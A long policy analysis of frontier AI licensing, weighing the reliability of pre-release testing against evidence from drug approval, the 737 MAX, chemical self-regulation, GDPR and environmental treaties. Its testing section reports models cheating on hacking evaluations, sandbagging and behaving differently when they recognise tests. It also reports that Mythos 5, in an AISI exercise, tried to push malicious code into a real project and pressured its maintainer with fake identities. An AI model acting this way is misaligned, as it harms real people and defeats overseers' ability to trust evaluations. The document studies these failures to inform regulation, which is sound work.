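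Even small updates can change what a model can do. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's older 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance. But the later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had managed before. A licence based on tests of the early version would not have reflected that result.

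Two competent testers can also give different impressions of the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In AISI's later test, the model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. The targets differed, and Irregular may have used a stricter standard for "fully hardened", so both testers could be right. On Irregular's short network-attack exercises, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, but their results on Zero Energy were almost as far apart as possible. To accept each other's test results, states would have to agree on the tasks, the effort allowed and who is competent to test.

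Testers also have to check a model's successes by reading the record of what it did, because a model that gets the answer by a shortcut may look more capable than it is. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. The opposite problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. AISI tried ten methods of detecting this in an exercise published in December 2025. A briefing from the House of Lords Library quotes the *International AI Safety Report* as saying that some systems show "rudimentary versions" of abilities that could undermine oversight. An agreement that relied on capability thresholds would be much less effective if a model could choose to score below them.

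### The July incident and its replay

Behaviour tests are harder to interpret. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on hacking challenges, with internet access on and safeguards off. In 10 of the runs, models went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

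AISI had deliberately connected the test environment to the internet, so the models had not broken out of it. Errors in some tasks also seemed to leave no permitted solution. These circumstances explain some of the behaviour, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations to find out whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. They observed how several models behaved and asked them directly about the limits of the task. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked separately, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real,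 unrelated person did not lower its rate of attack.

Newer Claude models attacked less in these replays, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested better training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved cautiously because they recognised an evaluation. If better training is the cause, the newer models should also behave better in real work, but if recognition is the cause, a regulator could approve a model that behaves well only when tested.

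A model does not always look safer when it recognises a test. Mythos 5 treated the idea that it was in a simulation as a reason to go ahead, whereas the newer models may have treated it as a reason to hold back. Testers therefore cannot correct for recognition by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation simulated. This is sensible, because otherwise any failure could be excused, but it does not settle how a regulator should interpret good behaviour.

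Hiding a test from a capable model is difficult. In April, AISI reported that it had put an AI agent in a closed environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still named the institute, inferred who one of its operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Newer models sometimes behave worse in tests than older ones. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is evidence against the theory that newer models in general behave well in tests because they recognise them. The theory could still be true of Claude, since developers train their models differently.

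AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and he read out parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), AISI says that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. AISI is "highly uncertain" but believes capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Tests would then fall further behind the models, especially tests of whether a model acts as intended.

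### Testing safeguards

Developers can measure safeguards by counting how often a model refuses forbidden requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its protections against hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a model with a high refusal rate can still be insecure because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt were independent and had an 8.5% chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. This estimate is rough because real attempts are not independent and a developer can suspend an account that keeps trying.

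In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said it had found a way around the safeguards of every frontier model it had tested, but that some newer safeguards took far more time and expertise to defeat, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. A licence that required unbreakable safeguards would therefore have blocked all of those models. A licence could instead require that safeguards take a minimum amount of effort to break, which could still separate strong protection from weak.

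### Have tests changed a release?

The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own tests showed how well the model could attack software, and the company itself decided to keep it from the public.

GPT-6 Astra is a weaker example. In August, OpenAI said that preliminary evaluations could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability. It strengthened the model's safeguards and in September released it first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The tests may well have influenced these decisions, but a delay of days is a small change. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, correctly identifying it as a very capable model, but judged that it could release the model with safeguards in place and did so.

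There is less evidence about outside tests. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024, and the companies released both. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled a release because an outside evaluator objected. Evaluators may have more influence on safeguards than on release dates, since a developer can fix a weakness without announcing a delay. OpenAI, for example, retests its models against safeguard bypasses found in earlier testing. It has also begun to require models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, which would cover even models it never releases.

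### False approvals and false refusals

A test can approve a dangerous model or reject a harmless one. Suppose developers submit 100 models, 10 of which would cause serious harm if released. A good test catches 8 of the 10 and a poor one catches 4, perhaps because some models recognise that they are being tested. Both tests also reject 9 of the 90 harmless models.

| Outcome | Good test | Poor test |
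|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models refused | 8 | 4 |
| Dangerous models approved (false approvals) | 2 | 6 |
| Harmless models refused (false refusals) | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless models approved | 81 | 81 |

The good test stops 8 harmful releases and makes 9 false refusals. Although more than half of its refusals are mistakes, it is worthwhile if a harmful release does more than 9/8, or about 1.1 times, as much damage as a false refusal. For the poor test the figure is 9/4, or 2.25 times. If a harmful release would be a catastrophe and a false refusal would mean a few months' delay, even the poor test is easily worthwhile. Testing does much worse if dangerous models are rare. With only 1 dangerous model among the 100, even the good test would refuse about 10 harmless ones for a four-in-five chance of catching the dangerous one.

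False approvals can also do harm by making customers and network defenders less careful with approved models. Without licensing, all 10 dangerous models reach the public. With the poor test, only 6 do, but licensing still makes matters worse overall if the damage per model rises by more than two thirds, since 6 × 1.67 is about 10. With the good test, the damage per model would have to rise more than fivefold. False assurance is therefore a serious objection to licensing only if the tests are poor.

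Nobody knows the real error rates of pre-release testing for frontier models, because a regulator rarely learns what a blocked model would have done and the worst harms are too rare to give a reliable rate. The benefit of correctly blocking a model may also be temporary. AISI found that leading open models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Holding back one company's model could give defenders several months to prepare, but it would not stop the ability from spreading unless other developers faced similar limits.

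### What weak tests imply for each side

Opponents of licensing can fairly say that a government should not certify what it cannot measure, but voluntary safety frameworks depend on the same uncertain science. Developers who follow these frameworks also choose the tests, decide how much effort to spend on them and interpret the results, while earning money from a release. In a September letter, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked ministers what confidence they had in developers' own tests and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

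Developers can overlook incidents by mistake as well as out of self-interest. When Anthropic searched its test records in July, it missed a set from tests that had also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company noticed the omission in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth intrusion, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The omission appears to have been an honest mistake, and Anthropic discovered it because it was preparing for an outside review.

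Weak tests are therefore at least as much a reason not to rely on developers' judgement as a reason not to require licences. An outside tester removes the conflict of interest but not the scientific uncertainty. The evidence supports a duty to test, give outsiders access and disclose the results much more strongly than it supports a rule that treats a pass as proof of safety. A clear failure should count for more than a pass, so there is also better support for a power to delay a model after a worrying result than for a general certificate of safety.

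### Testing after release

Some of the uncertainty shrinks only once a model is in use. Testers get more time, attackers discover new techniques, and developers add tools or update the model. For example, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June was discovered only after release. A licence that lasted indefinitely would not reflect such evidence.

Real use also produces information that laboratories don't have. Burnham told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The figure does not show which models the attackers used, and part of the increase may come from victims reporting more readily. If investigators could trace attacks to particular models, regulators could check whether the tests had predicted them and learn about false approvals.

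Testing after release is most useful for models that a developer hosts and can still change. For a model that people have already downloaded, a bad result is useful only for warning defenders and informing the decision on the next model. Errors in testing before release therefore matter most for open models.

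## Approval rules, self-regulation and innovation in other industries

Opponents of binding AI rules warn that they would stall the industry, while supporters say that companies will not regulate themselves effectively. Laws on frontier AI are too new to test either claim, but other industries provide some evidence. The United States has for decades required medicines and aircraft to be approved before sale, American chemical companies have run a large self-regulation programme, and the EU has imposed data protection duties on app developers. Researchers have measured some effects of these approaches, but others are disputed.

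### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Since 1938, US companies have had to show that new medicines are safe. That requirement became law the year after an untested preparation killed more than 100 people. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened, and companies usually did not have to prove under the 1938 law that a drug worked.

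Thalidomide, a German sedative, went on sale in the late 1950s and eventually reached 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with severe defects. On 12 September 1960, an American company applied to the FDA to sell it in the United States. The FDA recounts in its history of the case that a newly hired medical officer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the application because the clinical evidence was thin, despite intense pressure from the company. By late 1961, health officials abroad had linked the drug to the birth defects. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market, but the company had already distributed it to nearly 20,000 Americans through doctors, supposedly for experimental use. The FDA identified 17 American children with defects linked to it.

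In October 1962, Congress required companies to prove with controlled trials that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also gave the FDA supervision over tests on people and ended the rule that let a drug reach the market if the agency had not answered in time.

Critics dispute whether this law would have stopped thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, says the FDA was still reviewing the drug when the defects came to light and would probably have approved it eventually. It quotes two drug researchers who believe it could have passed even under the 1962 rules. If they are right, delay protected Americans more than testing did, because Kelsey held the drug back until doctors elsewhere had seen the harm. The 60-day period would have ended in November 1960, a year before the drug was banned, so automatic approval after a short fixed wait would have let it through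 unless someone kept objecting. Beier and MacCarthy's proposed AI licence has the same weakness, because it treats audits as approved after a set time.

### The cost in new drugs

The best-known estimate of how much the 1962 law reduced drug innovation is in Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as medicines from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

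To estimate how much of this fall the law caused, Peltzman modelled how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. In his model, companies want a certain number of drug formulas on the market, which depends on how many prescriptions people fill and how much they spend on doctors. Each year, companies close about two thirds of the gap between that number and the number already available. Peltzman fitted the model to data for 1948–62. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the following years, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

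He then estimated the effect on consumers, in 1970 dollars:

- They lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that companies did not introduce, over and above what they would have paid for them.
- They lost about $50 million a year because new drugs put less pressure on the prices of old ones.
- They saved at most $100–150 million a year on ineffective drugs, and less than half of that once he allowed for doctors learning from experience which drugs did not work.

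The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5–10% on all drug purchases. That figure excludes the law's effects on safety, which Peltzman treated separately and said made the loss larger. He also found that the law had not hurt drug producers, so the burden fell on patients.

His figure for waste is probably too low because it covered only new compounds. Most other new products were combinations of existing drugs, which medical experts criticised extensively. After reviewing the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, including combinations, the FDA judged about a third of them ineffective. The FDA was assessing the benefits of its own new powers, but it drew on panels of outside experts convened by the National Academy of Sciences.

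A more basic problem is that Peltzman attributed to the law everything his model could not explain. Other things changed at about the same time: thalidomide made doctors and companies more cautious, scientists developed more expensive safety tests, and researchers may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, tried to separate these influences by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies were working with the same science and had also been through the thalidomide scandal, but Britain did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research spending, in 1963 prices.

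| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, research productivity had fallen to about a sixth of its starting level in the United States and about a third in Britain. If the British fall reflects everything except American regulation, that regulation roughly halved American productivity. Grabowski and colleagues' fuller models produced a similar estimate, in which the law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3 and accounted for more than a third of the total increase. After Britain began requiring proof of effectiveness, its productivity fell by more than half, compared with about a quarter in the United States, which also suggests that regulation reduced productivity.

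The comparison has weaknesses. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963, and British companies designed many drugs with the American market in mind, so some of the British decline was also due to regulation, which would make the estimate too low. The British figures also include only two years before the American law, and an unusually good or bad pair of years could distort the result in either direction.

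Even so, these studies are good evidence that a demanding approval rule can make innovation much more expensive, but weaker evidence that it stalls an industry. Drug companies increased their research spending severalfold over the period, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected to stop introducing drugs.

### Faster reviews

Much of the burden of an approval rule depends on how fast the regulator works. The FDA took about 7 months to approve a new drug in 1962 and 27 months in the years after 1967, according to rough data from Grabowski and colleagues. From 1992, drug companies paid fees to support the FDA's reviews, and the agency committed to deadlines. Congress shortened the deadline for a standard review to ten months in 1997 and kept a six-month deadline for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). These deadlines are targets for finishing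 a review rather than measured approval times, but they are far below the post-1967 average of 27 months.

Critics of the fees feared the FDA would come to depend on the companies it regulated. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the deadlines instead, using approval times for new drugs from 1950 to 2004. They found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The main doubt is whether the deadlines caused those problems, since reviewers may take longest over drugs that are risky to begin with. If the deadlines did cause them, a regulator that must decide on an AI model within 30 days could make the same kind of mistake.

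Fast approval can also be very valuable. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Regulators still reviewed those vaccines before people received them, so this supports giving regulators the means to act quickly in an emergency rather than abolishing approval. A pandemic is also an extreme case, since each week of delay does far more harm than it would for an ordinary drug or a minor chatbot improvement.

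### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers also need government approval, but approval did not prevent two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

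The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating how Boeing designed the 737 MAX and how the FAA approved it. The committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of transparency, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to its *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The FAA had delegated some certification work to Boeing employees, who had duties to the regulator while working for a company under pressure to produce the aircraft. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that Boeing withheld crucial safety information and that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

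The evidence is one detailed investigation by the staff of the committee's Democratic majority. Investigators chose the case because the system had failed, so the investigation cannot show how often delegation leads to accidents or whether the FAA would have found the fault had it done all the work itself. Regulators delegate partly because the manufacturer's engineers know the product best, and an AI regulator would have the same reason. When the US government reviewed GPT-5.6 in two weeks, it relied on OpenAI's experts to answer questions. That help is useful, but letting the developer's staff also decide whether the answers are good enough is risky.

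Both crashes involved foreign airlines flying an aircraft that an American agency had certified. Mutual recognition of AI tests would create a similar dependence, since one country's poor review could put people at risk in every country that accepted it. States that want to recognise each other's tests therefore need a way to inspect the testers and withdraw recognition quickly.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

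In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% in 1980. Its main US trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

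Companies set their own targets under the programme. For example, a member had to work towards reducing its waste, but the code did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the main study.

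King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The number of companies taking part rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and these companies owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted each plant's reported emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, since some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. Large plants also pollute more than small ones, so they estimated what a plant of the same size in the same part of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

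Companies that joined the programme were already dirtier than comparable companies, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that some companies used membership to deflect outside pressure, since outsiders could not tell careful members from careless ones by the code alone.

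The finding that members improved more slowly than non-members is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies, the effect was no longer statistically significant. This test has little power because it can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Or the programme may have drawn attention to non-members and pushed them to improve, in which case it helped to reduce pollution even though its members did no better than other companies.

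Under voluntary AI commitments, as under the original Responsible Care programme, companies choose many of their own targets and nobody penalises those that fall short. But the two may attract different kinds of companies. Responsible Care attracted the dirtier chemical companies, whereas early signatories of the White House AI commitments scored better than later ones in Wang and colleagues' audit.

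### When self-regulation works

Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. Joseph Rees, whose research King and Lenox discuss, concluded that an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had been very successful at reducing the risk of accidents at American plants. The institute twice gave its own critical assessments to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them.

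This is a historical case study rather than a statistical comparison, and it cannot separate the effect of the institute from that of the commission. But it fits other research on voluntary environmental programmes. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies three recurring problems: poor performers join to improve their image, members put in less effort than they promised, and companies outside the programme benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that codes appeared only in industries that the public or the government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. Industries therefore tend to adopt codes when they need to repair their image, which makes them hard to compare with industries that have none.

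In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says more successful programmes have three things in common: campaigners or the threat of regulation put pressure on members, impartial outsiders check whether members comply, and the programme has a way to revise its rules. Auditors under the White House accord could put much more pressure on a company if they reported their findings to a regulator as well as to its board.

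The chemical industry later added some outside checks. By 2002, it had replaced the original codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King says that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme. Third-party verification made it harder for members to claim credit for security measures they had not taken. It is poor evidence on whether certification reduces pollution, because the verification that the representative described applied to security and began when American companies had new reasons to worry about security.

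American competition law limits how far companies can punish each other for breaking a joint code. An agreement among a few large, competing AI developers to delay products could look like a cartel, so the law might allow them to share safety methods but prevent them from enforcing a slowdown without government support.

### Data protection and the app market

Software may be a closer comparison for AI than drugs or chemicals. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. App developers had to ask users' permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and had to let users see, correct and erase their data. Developers did not need approval before releasing an app.

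Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. In their supply and demand model, which compared the long-run market with and without GDPR, the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

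Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and left out a key variable, so it probably overestimated how many exits the law caused. They thought other changes in the Play Store might explain the exits better. For example, if Google had removed many neglected apps at about the same time, anyone comparing the store before and after May 2018 would wrongly attribute those removals to the law. Peltzman's study had a similar problem, and the British comparison reduced the share of the decline that researchers could attribute to regulation. A control group is harder to find for apps because developers sell the same product worldwide and often change it for everyone.

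A count of apps also doesn't measure their quality. Users lose almost nothing when an app that nobody has opened for a year disappears, but they could lose a lot if an app that would have succeeded is never made. The halving of new entries is therefore more worrying than the exits, since nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed. But the estimated loss to consumers depends heavily on the model, because researchers cannot observe how people would have used apps that don't exist.

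The remaining apps also became less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the same research. Janßen and colleagues did not put a value on this gain in privacy, so their results show the law's harms but not whether the law was worthwhile.

The study weakens the assumption in the AI debate that only licences are expensive. The GDPR required no approval, yet it may have kept many products off the market. Its duties applied to small developers as well as large ones, and a small developer could easily decide that an app earning a few hundred euros a year was not worth the legal fees. A rule limited to frontier models would avoid most of this problem, so the app figures are weak evidence of what such a rule would cost.

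### Where frontier AI differs

The small number of frontier developers makes some kinds of regulation easier. After 1962, drug companies introduced their new drugs in larger markets than before, perhaps because they had to spread the fixed cost of approval over more sales. A frontier model already has a very large market, so the cost of testing is less likely to make it unprofitable. With so few companies, a regulator can also follow each one closely, as in the nuclear industry. But if an AI regulator came to depend on one developer's experts, it would have few alternatives. Researchers would also struggle to measure the effects of a rule, because they would have perhaps a dozen companies to study, whereas King and Lenox could compare thousands of plants.

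AI models also change much faster than drugs. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At the FDA's pace in the late 1960s, a frontier model approved that November would have dated from August 2024. Even the ten-month deadline for standard drug reviews would be too slow for frontier AI, unless a government wanted to slow the industry.

A short wait before deployment sets developers back much less if it applies to all of them. If every developer must wait two weeks, each model and its successor arrive two weeks late, so the model spends just as long on the market. If only one country requires the wait, a model that would have led the field for four months loses more than a tenth of that lead to foreign competitors. This is a better argument for international rules than for no rules, but it holds only if most frontier states take part.

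Regulators can often limit the damage from a mistaken approval of a drug or an aircraft. The FDA launched a nationwide effort to recover supplies of thalidomide, and aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash. These steps prevented further harm, though they couldn't help those already harmed. A developer can likewise withdraw a model it hosts, but not one it has released openly. The case for requiring approval before release is therefore stronger for open models, if the tests can detect the danger. But requiring approval would also have a greater drawback for open models, because it would delay everyone who wants to study or adapt them.

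Harm from AI can also cross borders more easily than harm from medicines. Thalidomide harmed the children of women who took it, so refusing to approve it protected most American families even while other countries sold it. Refusing to approve an AI model protects a country much less, because someone abroad can use the model to attack its hospitals or banks. National approval can therefore work well for medicines without an international agreement, but it works much less well for models that can help with cyberattacks.

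An international rule would have one disadvantage that national drug rules did not. Kelsey's delay worked because other countries had already released thalidomide and discovered the terrible harm it did to their citizens. If every country held back a new AI model for the same period, none could learn from another's experience in that time. A rule could partly make up for this by requiring developers to give the model first to a limited group with strong security, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and to report that group's findings before wider release.

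## How earlier treaties and pledges between states performed

No authority can regulate states the way the FDA regulates drug companies, so the value of an international AI agreement depends on whether governments behave differently after signing it. Researchers have tried to measure this across many treaties, and comparing a few well-documented agreements helps show what effect particular clauses have.

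### What the pooled studies found

The largest review of the evidence appeared in 2022. Steven Hoffman, who led it, writes in a summary for Democracy Without Borders that his team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties statistically. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine, his co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

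Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that a breach will have few consequences for them.

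The review also compared four ways of holding states to account. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results outside trade and finance, but procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. This weakens the case for Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, which relies on openness and independent checks and includes no penalty.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these findings. The review combined z-statistics, which measure how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is. A treaty with a modest real effect could therefore easily look useless. States may also accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. Spilker (2012) raised this objection to the claim that trade agreements with enforceable terms improve human rights, because governments consider the likely consequences before they sign.

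Trade agreements may be easier to enforce. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and the EU prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU imposed its own. The EU could punish the United States without hurting anyone else, but nobody can withhold a stable climate, or protection from a catastrophic AI release, from a single offender.

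### Whether treaties change states or select them

States choose which treaties to join, so high compliance may mean only that a treaty required little, as Downs and colleagues argued. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty shows how hard it is to distinguish this from a real change in conduct. States that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) used data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for those that had not. But the biggest change came about four years before signing, when the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The Fund encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so much of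 the gap existed before the legal duty did.

Beth Simmons had earlier estimated that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after allowing for measurable differences between countries. Von Stein also tried to allow for influences that nobody can measure, such as political will, and estimated a reduction of about 13 points. She concluded that the commitment did little to constrain states.

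Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of the difference came from other choices in von Stein's model, especially how it handled time. In their replication, correcting for selection alone reduced the estimated effect only from 16 points to 13. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they got a result close to the original. They also argued that a government may change its conduct before signing because it intends to sign, in which case that change is partly an effect of the treaty.

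The best point is that a treaty can both attract governments that mean to comply and make it harder for them to change their minds. The second effect could matter a great deal if a domestic AI company later presses its government to relax the rules. But the IMF evidence concerns a rule on payments, where breaking a promise could frighten investors. It is unclear whether investors would punish a government for relaxing an AI safety rule, and they might even welcome it.

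### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, succeeded, while the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, largely failed. Both set binding numerical limits with dates, so legal form cannot explain the difference.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) gave outsiders a reason to join by restricting trade with them. Parties had to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. A non-party could be exempted if the parties found that it was obeying the limits anyway, so the penalty depended on a country's conduct and not only on whether it had signed. Barrett notes that the threat was enough and the parties never had to impose the restrictions.

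Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay compliance for ten years, and richer countries paid their costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. A developing country that could not comply for lack of support could notify the secretariat. This notice suspended the procedure for dealing with breaches until the parties had considered the case.

The parties could also tighten limits without a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt an adjustment, provided it includes majorities of both developing and other countries. The change then binds every party, normally after six months. The original text required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century, but later adjustments required most developed countries to stop by 1996. Adding a new chemical, however, takes an amendment, which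 each country must ratify, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

The Kyoto Protocol had weaker incentives. It required industrialised countries to cut emissions by about 5% on average between 2008 and 2012, and set no limits for developing countries. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. But that country also had to agree to its next target, so it could demand a generous one or leave. Barrett called the penalty "phantom". The United States never ratified the treaty. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30% above its target, and it withdrew in 2011.

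Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period had met their commitments, nine of them by buying credits from abroad. Russia could have complied without any climate policy, because its emissions in 2005 were already 29% below its limit after the collapse of Soviet industry. Global emissions kept rising, so judging Kyoto by compliance alone would overstate its success.

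Ozone depletion and climate change were also very different problems. Replacing the ozone chemicals was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell substitutes. Sunstein (2008) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States joined the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol mainly because of what it expected each to cost and achieve. Magraw (2008) replied that this comparison understates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. The Montreal Protocol's clauses therefore explain only part of its success.

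Frontier AI has few producers, as ozone-depleting chemicals did. But no AI company has a safe substitute ready to sell, and a developer that holds back a model may lose far more than a chemical company did by changing its product.

Even the Montreal Protocol has a harmful gap, because its definition of production leaves out chemicals that manufacturers use up entirely in making other products. The International Ozone Commission reports in *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) that factories are releasing more of these chemicals than expected. These emissions and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), although NOAA (2026) reports that long-term recovery is still on track. Negotiators exempted this industrial use because they did not expect the chemicals to reach the atmosphere. An exemption for AI models used only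 inside a company rests on a similar expectation that the models will stay there, which the escapes of summer 2026 have already weakened.

### Paris and unenforced pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each party to submit a national climate target every five years and report on its progress, but each party chooses its own target and has no legal duty to achieve it. This made joining easy. President Obama could accept the agreement without a Senate vote, and nearly every country joined, including China and India, which had no emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol.

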